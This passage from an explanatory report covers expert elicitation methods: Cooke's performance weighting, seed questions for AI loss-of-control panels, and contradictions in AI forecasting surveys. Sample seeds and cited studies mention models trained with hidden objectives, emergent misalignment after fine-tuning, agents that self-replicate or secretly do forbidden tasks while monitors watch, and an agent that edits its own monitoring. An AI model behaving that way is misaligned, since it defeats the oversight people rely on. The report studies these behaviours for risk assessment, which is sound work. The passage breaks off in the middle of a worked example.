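Colleagues may not notice an expert's incompetence either. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts rated each other. The ratings matched experience and publication records but not performance on the seed questions. In another study, weighting experts by citations produced combined judgments with unacceptably low statistical accuracy.

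### Do the weights work on new questions?

In the Great Lakes study, the researchers used the same 13 questions to choose the weights and to score the result, which inflates the weights' score. Performance weights beat equal weights in 31 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies on the product of accuracy and information, but all of those comparisons have the same flaw. Scoring the weights on the target questions would avoid it, but researchers obtained the answers for only two of 45 early studies and none of the 33 later ones, since people tend to ask experts about things they can't measure.

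Robert Clemen, a critic of the method, proposed another test in 2008. He removed one seed question, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked how well the new combination predicted the answer to the removed question. He repeated this for every seed question in 14 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in at least nine studies about 21% of the time.

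Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the tester removes one of the tails, the first expert seems to have done better and gets 80% of the weight. The combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, and the tester scores it on the tail he removed. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the combined forecast does worse than 50% on every toss.

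The bias is real, although the example uses a simpler kind of weight than the classical model does. The bias also exposes a weakness in Cooke's method. Colson and Cooke note that removing one seed question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more, so a panelist's influence over a government decision may depend on whether the organisers happened to include one particular question.

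Later researchers split the seeds into larger groups, using one group to set the weights and the other to test them. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible split (1,022 for ten seeds). By Colson and Cooke's count, performance weights won in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in Eggstaff's program and applied it to the 33 newer studies. They argue for using 80% of the seeds to set the weights, because weights set with fewer seeds are too unstable. With that split, performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

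Performance weights therefore usually score higher than equal weights, but by much less when tested on new seed questions. In the 33 studies, their combined score averaged 3.4 times that of equal weights when the researchers reused the same seeds, and only 1.4 times when they tested on new ones. On new questions, performance weights had slightly lower statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 in the 49 studies compared with 0.54 for equal weights, though both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would average. Their combined score was still higher because they gave narrower ranges.

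Whether this is a better answer depends partly on what the ministry needs. Cooke multiplies accuracy by information, so a combination can score higher by giving up a little accuracy for a lot of precision. That trade may suit an engineer choosing the height of a dyke, but a ministry that mainly wants to avoid false confidence about AI could reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

Cooke and colleagues also compared how close the middle estimates came to the truth, using the simple average of the experts' middle estimates as a baseline. Its errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted one. Going from 1.65 to 1 reduces the error by about 39%, though they describe it as a 65% reduction. By the same arithmetic, equal weights reduced the error by about 32%. Most of the improvement therefore came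 from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which doesn't require seed questions. In the Salmonella example, the average of the middle estimates was 533, while both combinations came close to the true figure of 200.

Performance weighting also depends on having at least one expert who scores well. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, its advantage over equal weighting on new questions averaged 54% when the best expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and 14% otherwise. In one study of surgical procedures, the best expert scored only 0.03, and performance weighting did worse than equal weighting however the researchers split the seed questions. If nobody on a panel scores well, the commissioner should probably weight everyone equally and treat the result with caution.

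### Are the differences between experts only luck?

Nadia may have had a lucky set of questions and Victor an unlucky one. If experts differ only by luck, there is no reason to weight them differently. Cooke and colleagues call this possibility the random expert hypothesis, and they tested it by shuffling answers among the members of each panel.

Suppose a panel has 15 members and ten seeds. For each seed, a computer deals the 15 answers out at random to 15 imaginary experts, so each imaginary expert gets a mixture of real people's answers. If Victor always gives narrow ranges, shuffling will spread his misses over the whole panel, and no imaginary expert will do as badly as he did or as well as Nadia did. If luck explains the differences between the real experts, the shuffled panels should look much like the real one.

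The researchers shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 20 studies, the average statistical accuracy of the real panel was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone should have produced two or three such studies. They found similar results for the best score, the worst score and the spread of scores in each panel. The differences also tended to be clearer in studies with more seeds, as they should be if some experts really are better than others.

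Harkema (2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft that Cooke helped supervise, also rejected the hypothesis for all the studies combined, but could not reject it for the health or policy studies separately. Real differences are harder to detect in smaller groups of studies, so this is weak evidence that health experts are all alike.

Cooke and colleagues estimate that experts may differ only by luck in about a fifth of panels. They get this figure by adding the p-values of the 49 studies, which total 10.6. But a p-value is not the probability that the experts differ only by luck. When they do differ only by luck, p-values average 0.5, so about 21 such panels could produce the same total if the p-values of the other 28 were close to zero. The share could therefore be as high as two fifths, and a commissioner can't assume that her own panel's scores reflect skill.

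The test also can't distinguish a lack of skill from a bad day. If Victor had slept badly, all ten of his answers might suffer, and shuffling would make him look like a persistently poor judge. Asking him a second set of seed questions a month later would help distinguish the two.

### Where the dispute stands

The small number of seeds remains a serious problem. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds, more than most. Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 of those seeds to set the weights. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had no weight under some sets of seeds and all of it under others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method in general but can't validate the particular weights one panel produces.

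Equal weighting is a strong competitor to performance weighting. Although nearly three quarters of the experts in the 33 studies scored below 0.05, no equally weighted combination scored below 0.04. When overprecise experts disagree, averaging their probabilities produces a wide range that is more likely to include the truth. Cooke replies that such ranges are often too wide to be useful, and that even the best expert alone usually had a better combined score than the equal average on the original seeds. Averaging also helps less when all the experts make the same mistake.

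Critics also ask whether seeds can represent the questions that matter. In *Building on Foundations* (Nane and Hanea, 2021), an interview with two fellow researchers, Cooke calls it "a bald assumption" to say that they can't. He asks critics whether they would give equal weight to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was hugely overconfident. Few people would, but they could prefer Nadia to Victor without giving her 1,800 times his weight, and such a ratio is harder to defend the further the target question is from the seeds.

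Others object that Cooke combines p-values and personal probabilities, which belong to different schools of statistics. He replies that combining experts is an engineering problem, like designing a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws but can't be derived from them. He says organisers should vary the arbitrary settings to see whether the result changes. This defence is fair as long as the method works, so it depends on the same cross-validation evidence.

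Cooke also isn't very worried about experts cheating. He says it would be easy to spot, and that he and his colleagues suspected only one expert of letting business interests shape his answers. But a panelist could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then slant his answers to the target questions, which nobody can score. Mixing the two kinds of question in random order makes this harder, but only if the seeds ask about the future, because he can recognize seeds that ask about the past.

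Most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and people who have worked with him, partly because he found errors in other researchers' programs and set aside the results. His criticisms are specific, and he has published the data, so others can check them. The US National Academies recommended Cooke's method in 2017 for estimating the social cost of carbon, which is the damage that each extra tonne of emissions does. The method takes more effort than an ordinary survey, because analysts usually question experts in person, for up to four hours each. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to many people and hoping enough reply. Many surveys of AI researchers work that way.

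A commissioner can benefit from the seed questions without settling the argument about weights. She can average the panel's answers equally and still use each person's statistical accuracy to decide whose narrow ranges to question. Suppose seven of Victor's last ten ranges were wrong. Whether he now says he is 90% sure that AI will cause 0 to 100 deaths in the next decade or that it will cause one million to two million, she can use that record to question his range.

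## Questions with known answers for AI safety panels

Experts on the Great Lakes can answer seed questions about fish because government agencies record the weight of the catch every year. Nobody keeps comparable records of AI systems escaping human control, so the organisers of an AI safety panel have to search harder for seed questions or make their own.

A good seed question requires the same reasoning as the target question, or at least one step of it. Suppose a ministry asks how likely it is that by 2040 an AI system will keep acting against its developer's wishes and nobody will be able to stop it. A panelist has to judge whether such systems will be able to evade control, whether they will tend to do so, whether people will notice in time, and whether companies will release them anyway. A question about how often monitoring software catches a misbehaving AI agent tests the third judgment,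 while a question about how many people work at OpenAI tests none of them. No seed question tests how well the panelist combines the four judgments.

The panelist must also be unable to look up the answer. This is hard to ensure in a field where researchers post most results online, and where a panelist may have reviewed the paper or talked with the team. The organisers must also fix the rules for resolving the question before anyone answers it.

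The need for questions with checkable answers conflicts with the need for questions close to the judgment being tested. Organisers can easily check an answer about a benchmark score, but they learn little from it about a panelist's judgment of control. A question about whether a model "really" wants to escape is close to that judgment, but it is nearly impossible to resolve.

### What AI systems can do now

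The questions with known answers that are easiest to prepare are about systems that already exist, because organisers can run a test themselves or hide part of a table of results. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) hid results to check panels made of language models. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model play all the experts, each with a different professional background, and estimate quantities such as the chance that a cyberattack succeeds.

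To test whether such estimates could be trusted, they took three cybersecurity benchmarks on which researchers had tested between 10 and 23 AI agents. They hid one success rate at a time and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average success rate missed by 12 to 20 points.

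The panelists' ranges were much worse, which a commissioner who saw only the correlations would have missed. The ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat them as calibrated.

On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. The target question is about systems more capable than today's, so organisers who copy this test for human panelists should hide the strongest system's result rather than that of a randomly chosen system.

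Lorenz and Fritz also varied how much the panel knew. When they removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations on two benchmarks were negative (−0.22 and −0.40). With full information they rose to 0.97 and 0.92. The correlations were probably negative because hiding a strong agent lowers the average of the others, so anyone who guesses near that average guesses lowest when the answer is highest. Organisers could run the same comparison on people by asking for estimates before and after revealing which systems the figures describe. If a panelist's estimates don't improve, she probably has little useful knowledge of those systems.

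Seed questions about capabilities have two drawbacks. Panelists can often find the results online, so organisers need to supervise them as they answer or use unpublished tests. Panelists can also know what AI agents are able to do without knowing what the agents tend to do when nobody has told them to.

### Forecasts due within months

Panelists can't look up the answers to questions about studies that haven't been run yet. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) hope to publish predictions of the results of uplift studies before the studies are run. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. For example, a panelist might predict that access to a certain model will raise the share of novices who can break into a test network from 10% to between 15% and 40%. The result would test one step in her reasoning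 about how AI capabilities lead to harm.

Organisers can also ask about events outside the laboratory. One of Murray and colleagues' risk models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI models score near the top of a benchmark called BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect security firms to be able to detect a rise that large. But AI models and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, so it would be hard to tell how much of the rise a given level of AI capability had caused. This is a serious problem for testing a risk model. It matters less for scoring a panelist, because the organisers need only the number of attacks, although she could still get that number right for the wrong reason.

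The ministry may not want to wait for the answers. If it doesn't have to act before the forecasts resolve, it can collect the panel's target estimates immediately and add the scores later. The organisers should spread the forecasts over different subjects, so that they don't all depend on the same model release.

### Experiments that nobody has published

Some of the most relevant seed questions ask panelists to predict the result of a safety experiment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that they had done "a little survey" asking people to predict the result without telling them what it was, and that people did not expect it.

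A survey like this can show that a result surprised the field, but it is a poor way to identify which experts are competent. If nearly everyone thought the result unlikely, their answers barely distinguish them. The few who predicted it may understand how training works, or they may expect models to misbehave in every experiment.

Organisers therefore have to include experiments that found little effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A worried panelist who had given each model an 80% chance of showing the effect would have expected it in about 10 of them, while a sceptic who had given each 20% would have expected it in about 2.

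| Models the organisers ask about | Worried panelist's Brier score | Sceptic's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 2 that showed the effect | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| All 12 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The sceptic does much better on the full set, but this doesn't make him right about emergent misalignment in general. The same paper cites another study in which the effect appeared under all four pretraining conditions tested, and the worried panelist would have done better on questions from that study. Seed questions from famous results favour worried panelists and those from failed replications favour sceptics, so it is safer to choose the experiments before anyone knows the results and keep all of them.

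The organisers also have to specify the experiment in detail. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment depends on the model, the training data, the training set-up, who or what judges the answers, and which score counts as misaligned. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general abilities, and it can be hard to tell a malicious answer from a nonsensical one. "Will fine-tuning on insecure code make the model misaligned?" is therefore too vague to be a seed. The organisers need to name the model, the data, the test questions, the judge and the threshold, and say how they will score nonsensical answers.

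Suitable experiments are scarce. *Training model to predict its own generalization* taught language models to forecast what further training would do to them, but could not test the method on the most surprising kinds of result because it had too few examples that smaller models would reproduce. A ministry would probably have to ask several research groups to share results in confidence before publication, and keep those groups' close colleagues off the panel.

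Organisers would also have to check that no panelist had already heard the results. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a similar problem with language models. The project hid most of the experiments in four alignment papers and asked models to guess what they were. It also asked the models whether they already knew the papers. A reader pointed out that one model claimed to recognise a paper that came out after the model did. He suggested giving a model the paper's title and author names and asking for every detail it could remember. Organisers can do the same with panelists after they have answered, although a panelist could still hide what she knows.

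That project's results are also a reason to draw seeds from many papers. With up to 64 guesses each, the models together found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another, and results varied more between papers than between models. If the same is true of human panelists, a score based on one or two papers could depend more on which papers were chosen than on the panelist. A guess counted as correct if it named the right experiment, even if it predicted the opposite result, so the project tested skill at planning research, not at forecasting results.

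### Planted flaws

Organisers can avoid disputes about the correct answer by training a model so that they know the answer in advance. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then had teams of researchers who didn't know the objective investigate the model. For a seed question, organisers could give panelists several models and ask how likely each one is to have a hidden objective. Some of the models must have none, because otherwise a panelist who suspects every model would get full marks.

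The flaw is artificial, though. A goal that researchers train into a model over a few days may leave clearer traces than one that develops by accident, or it may be harder to find because the researchers took care to hide it. An investigation also takes a lot of time and technical skill, so a good forecaster who has never examined a model could fail.

Planting errors in a document takes much less effort. Murray and colleagues tried this on a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing their estimates for a ransomware attack on a small company. They warned him that some of the values might be false, then changed 3 of the 12 probabilities and rewrote the reasons to match.

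| Step in the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting the company's files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

He disputed all three false values, each time in the direction of the original estimate, and Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned. But they report only his comments on those three, so readers can't tell how many of the nine genuine values he also disputed. He would have caught all three false values 38% of the time by disputing nine of the twelve values at random, and every time by disputing all twelve.

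Organisers can fix this by asking for the probability that each value is false. Suppose one reviewer says 80% for the three false values and 10% for the other nine, while another says 90% for all twelve. Both spotted every error, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.02 and the second gets 0.61. The organisers shouldn't reveal how many values they changed, and they should make some estimates too alarming and others too reassuring. They also need to be confident in the genuine values. Murray and colleagues labelled the evidence for all three original estimates as weak, so an expert who disputed those could have been right.

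### What AI risk panels do now

Murray and colleagues use a structured method called the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first studies the material and gives estimates and reasons alone. The group then discusses the estimates, especially where they differ most. Each expert privately revises them, without having to agree with anyone, and the organisers combine the revised figures. For every quantity, the experts answer four questions:

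1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the true value?

Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. Murray and colleagues also teach the experts good forecasting habits, give them "simple calibration exercises" and bring in superforecasters to question their reasoning. But they report no scores from the exercises and give every expert equal weight, so the exercises serve as training rather than a test.

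The organisers could easily test each expert's calibration on questions with known answers by comparing her average confidence with the share of her ranges that contain the truth. To apply Cooke's classical model, they would first have to convert everyone's ranges to the same level of confidence. A common shortcut is to stretch each side of the range in proportion to the confidence level, so a best guess of 50 with an 80% range of 34 to 66 becomes a 90% range of 32 to 68. This is only an approximation, so if the organisers plan to score the answers, they should ask directly for 5%, 50% and 95% values. The extra work would be small, since experts already spend up to a month, part-time, on a single risk model.

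*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the largest of these panels, with 272 members, in a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They chose which of 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, then divided 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual.

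Saeri and colleagues do not report scoring their panelists on questions with known answers. They acknowledge that their experts are not "forecasters with a track record", that their probabilities may be less well calibrated than forecasters' would be, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Readers could still mistake the precision of the results for accuracy. The panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If the experts all make the same mistake, surveying more of them will narrow the interval without correcting the average.

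Because the rounds were a month apart, the organisers could have asked seed questions in September that resolved before November, then shown the panelists their own scores before they gave their final answers.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risks. They did not estimate the risks as a panel, and the published account mentions no scoring. Jackson and colleagues call calibrating language models' estimates against ground truth "a key unresolved challenge". They add that groups of human experts disagree with one another, so human estimates are an uncertain standard too. Their research priorities include testing whether language models can stand in for experts, but not testing the human experts themselves.

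They do suggest checking parts of a risk model against uplift studies. Researchers could use the same results to score the people who supplied the model's numbers. This would partly address the problem, raised by Jackson and colleagues, that nobody can validate a model of catastrophes against outcomes without waiting for the catastrophes it is supposed to help prevent.

Only one of these projects, by Lorenz and Fritz, reports scoring a whole panel on questions with known answers, and the panelists were language models. Lorenz and Fritz regard good calibration on similar, checkable questions as necessary for trusting an estimator, and there is no obvious reason to hold human experts to a lower standard.

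### Six sample seeds

The questions below would suit a panel on loss of control. The first five have numerical answers, so panelists can give 5%, 50% and 95% values for each.

1. *Organisers tell a named AI model to copy itself to another computer in a closed test network and give it 50 attempts. How many succeed?* This tests what the model can do when someone tells it to, which says little about whether it would ever try unprompted. The answer also depends on how well the organisers secured the network.

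2. *What will be the highest score on a named benchmark of long software tasks on 1 June?* A panelist can do well by extending last year's trend, without understanding anything about control.

3. *How many cases of an AI agent acting against its instructions will three named companies publish between 1 January and 30 June?* The number depends on the companies' honesty as well as on their agents. A careful company that looks for such cases may publish more than a careless one.

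4. *Researchers fine-tuned 12 named models on insecure code, three times each. In how many models did more than 5% of answers to a fixed set of unrelated questions count as misaligned every time?* A panelist who remembers the earlier replication could just answer 2. Malicious answers in a chat are also a long way from an attempt to escape control.

5. *Monitoring software reads the records of 400 honest runs by an AI agent and 40 in which the agent secretly did a forbidden task. If it may wrongly flag no more than 4 honest runs, how many of the 40 does it catch?* The researchers had to tell the agent to misbehave. An agent that did so for its own reasons might hide it better, or might not think to hide it at all.

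6. *Researchers trained a hidden goal into one of these four models. After a day with all four, how likely do you think each one is to have it?* The panelist spends a whole day on one answer, and a pure guess picks the right model a quarter of the time. Because the question asks for probabilities of yes-or-no events, the organisers also have to score it separately from the others.

Six seed questions are too few, given that Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. Organisers can write more by changing the model in the first question, the training data in the fourth or the forbidden task in the fifth. But they should also include unrelated experiments, because variants of the same experiment tend to have similar results.

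Before the panel meets, the organisers should try the seed questions on a few machine-learning students and a few safety researchers who won't be on it. If the students do just as well, the questions may not require expertise in AI safety, or the researchers may lack it. The organisers can compare the two groups' reasons to see which explanation is more likely, and replace any question that people can answer well without thinking about how AI systems behave.

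## Checking survey answers for contradictions

Organisers can score seed questions only once someone knows the answers. They can check for contradictions sooner, because if two answers can't both be right, at least one must be wrong. Suppose a panelist says there is a 70% chance that an AI agent will break out of a certain test network this year and, ten questions later, a 40% chance that none will. Her probabilities add up to 110%. Answers of 65% and 35% would have given her a slightly lower total squared error in either case: 0.245 instead of 0.25 if an agent breaks out, and 0.845 instead of 0.85 if none does. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but the error may be small, and organisers can't tell from the contradiction alone which answer is wrong.

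### Tasks and occupations

The best-known contradiction in AI forecasting comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs every few years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey used two versions of a question about when machines would outperform people at everything.

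| Version | Definition | Even odds by | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | 1,714 |
| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 | 774 |

Both versions told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

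High-level machine intelligence nearly implies full automation of labor. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and deciding what to do when something goes wrong, and combining these is a task too. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's whole job, and any other job. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the respondents' combined forecast put it 69 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

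In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants answered the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, so their answers don't prove that any particular respondent contradicted himself. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, which allows a rough estimate of how many people would have contradicted themselves if asked both.

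*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the answers of respondents asked how many years it would take to reach even odds. About 85% of those asked about tasks said 50 years or less, and about half of those asked about occupations said 70 years or more. If the groups were alike, at least 35% of people (85% + 50% − 100%) would have given both answers if asked each question separately, though nobody can tell which people these are.

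Some respondents may have been consistent, because only the tasks question told them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a world war could therefore give a later date for occupations. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. In the combined forecasts, the chance of full automation of labor reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of high-level machine intelligence is already above 50%. For both forecasts to be right, the chance of a major disruption by 2051 would have to be at least 60%, even if disruption always prevented full automation (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

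In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest other explanations. Respondents who got the occupations question were first asked to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, despite the instructions. That last mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it too when they describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, although its wording rules that out.

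### Small changes in the question

The organisers also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and, usually, 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, those who named years put even odds 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put them 34 years away. For the automation of retail sales jobs, the typical respondent who gave probabilities put even odds at 2043, but about 85% of those who named years expected even odds by then. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts. Each respondent used only one form, so this gap doesn't identify careless individuals either.

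Answers about extinction show a similar problem. One group gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. But the median was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one, and the averages were 16.2% and 19.4%. Given the spread of the answers, chance would produce a gap that large between the averages less than 1% of the time. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

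People outside the field can be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave answers nearly a million times lower. AI researchers may be harder to sway because they have more practice with numbers, but a commissioner should still be wary of a forecast based on only one wording of the question.

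### From many answers to one date

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline years, 2047 and 2116, are when these averages reach 50%, so they need not match any respondent's own forecast.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

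The method of averaging matters more. If five people give an event chances of 0%, 0%, 2%, 40% and 90%, the mean is about 26% and the median is 2%. The choice of questions to combine matters too, as Adamczewski's figures show.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

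His date for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116. Many respondents gave a probability near 0% for 2100 and many others near 100%, so an even-odds date around then describes few people's views.

Adamczewski prefers the combined forecast because readers who get two dates tend to pick one. Of the seven articles he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks. Combining the questions prevents this, but a reader who sees only 2073 can't tell that the respondents' answers depended heavily on a single word. A commissioner who wants to know how far to trust a panel needs both dates. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

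### When one person's answers conflict

Some ESPAI respondents contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people (196 elsewhere in the paper), about 7% of those who answered questions about dates, because they gave an event a lower probability over a longer period. An event can't have a 50% chance of happening within 10 years and a 30% chance of happening within 20, because the 20 years include the first 10. Removing such answers is sensible when estimating a date, but it makes the published forecasts look more coherent than the respondents were.

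Some of these people may have misread the question rather than been bad at probability. Someone who answers 50%, 30% and 20% may have thought it asked about three separate periods and divided 100% among them. Grace and colleagues suspected this misunderstanding, and when someone had given falling probabilities, they discarded that person's other answers that added up to 100%.

A much smaller panel, of nine cybersecurity experts, produced two odd results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) applied the IDEA protocol to a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts received a baseline for each quantity, such as the number of attackers or the chance that a step succeeds, which assumed that AI gives criminals no real help. They then estimated the same quantity if criminals had an AI that could solve a given benchmark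 task, for each of five increasingly difficult tasks.

One expert gave an estimate only a third as high as the baseline, which implies that a capable AI would make the criminals less effective. Murray and colleagues think he may have ignored the baseline. He may instead have thought the baseline was far too high, in which case his estimate matched his own beliefs but was useless for measuring the effect of AI. Organisers can find out by asking experts for their own baseline first.

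In the other case, an expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks. This isn't a contradiction, even though it looks lazy. An AI that can solve the hardest task can also solve the easier ones, so the estimates shouldn't fall as the tasks get harder, but they don't have to rise. The expert may have believed that the benchmark had nothing to do with the quantity being estimated. Murray and colleagues admit that their benchmarks don't cover some of the skills attackers need, such as deceiving employees. The experts had to explain their estimates in writing, so the organisers could check whether this expert had a reason for giving the same answer each time.

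Murray and colleagues also measured "coherence to consensus", the correlation between how far an expert's estimates are from the group's average and how wide the expert's ranges are. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Despite its name, it doesn't detect contradictions. An expert who confidently disagrees with everyone gets a low score but may be right.

### Contradiction checks for a panel

To catch contradictions by individuals, organisers have to ask the same person both questions, which the ESPAI avoided doing. The examples below include a worried and a sceptical panelist for each check.

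| Check | Worried panelist | Sceptical panelist |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 100% | 60% that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, 55% that it doesn't | 1% that it does, 90% that it doesn't |
| A broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one | 20% that AI kills over a million people by 2100, 30% that it kills over a billion | 0.5% that AI kills over a million people by 2050, 0.1% by 2100 |
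| The probabilities of the steps multiply to the probability of the whole | Four steps at 50%, 40%, 30% and 50%, which make 3%, but 20% overall | Four steps at 80%, 60%, 50% and 50%, which make 12%, but 0.5% overall |
| A year and a probability match | Even odds of an event by 2035, but later a 20% chance by 2035 | Even odds by 2100, but later an 80% chance by 2100 |

The check on steps must be worded so that each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and so that the overall outcome is impossible unless every step happens. Otherwise the worried panelist can fairly reply that her 20% includes other routes to catastrophe.

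The organisers should place related questions far apart. When panelists see them together, they can make the answers fit without thinking harder about AI. Murray and colleagues suspect that their experts' estimates rose neatly with the difficulty of the tasks partly because the experts saw all the tasks at once. Every panelist should also get the same number of checks, since those who answer more questions have more chances to contradict themselves. The organisers should ignore differences that rounding could explain.

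Next, the organizers can privately show each panelist her conflicting answers and ask her to correct them and explain the correction. Her response is more informative than the number of contradictions. A panelist who immediately sees that her 30% should have been lower has made an ordinary error. One who insists that AI could be more likely to kill at least a billion people than at least a million, because "the big scenarios are the realistic ones", doesn't recognize the mistake even when shown it.

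Organisers should also repeat some questions three or four weeks later, without showing panelists their first answers. They should compare the answers as odds, not by subtracting percentages. A move from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five, while a move from 41% to 45% raises them by less than a fifth. News about AI can justify a large change, so before the second round each panelist should write down what has changed her mind since the first. If someone goes from 5% to 40% and can't give a reason, organisers should not give either answer much weight.

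### The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index

Giving the same answer twice is not enough, because a panelist who says 50% to everything will always repeat himself. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore proposed an index that also rewards people for telling cases apart. They named it partly after the statistician William Cochran. It is

differences between cases / inconsistency on repeats.

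If a panelist rates n cases r times each, the top of the fraction is

r × Σ(average for the case − overall average)² / (n − 1)

and the bottom is

Σ(rating − average for the case)² / (n(r − 1)).

Suppose two panelists rate the danger of four uses of AI from 0 to 100, and do it again a month later.

| Use of AI | Priya | Oskar |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that suggests recipes | 10, then 20 | 40, then 60 |
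| Agent that answers customers' emails | 30, then 20 | 50, then 30 |
| Agent that can spend the company's money | 50, then 60 | 60, then 40 |
| Agent that can edit its own monitoring software | 80, then 70 | 50, then 70 |

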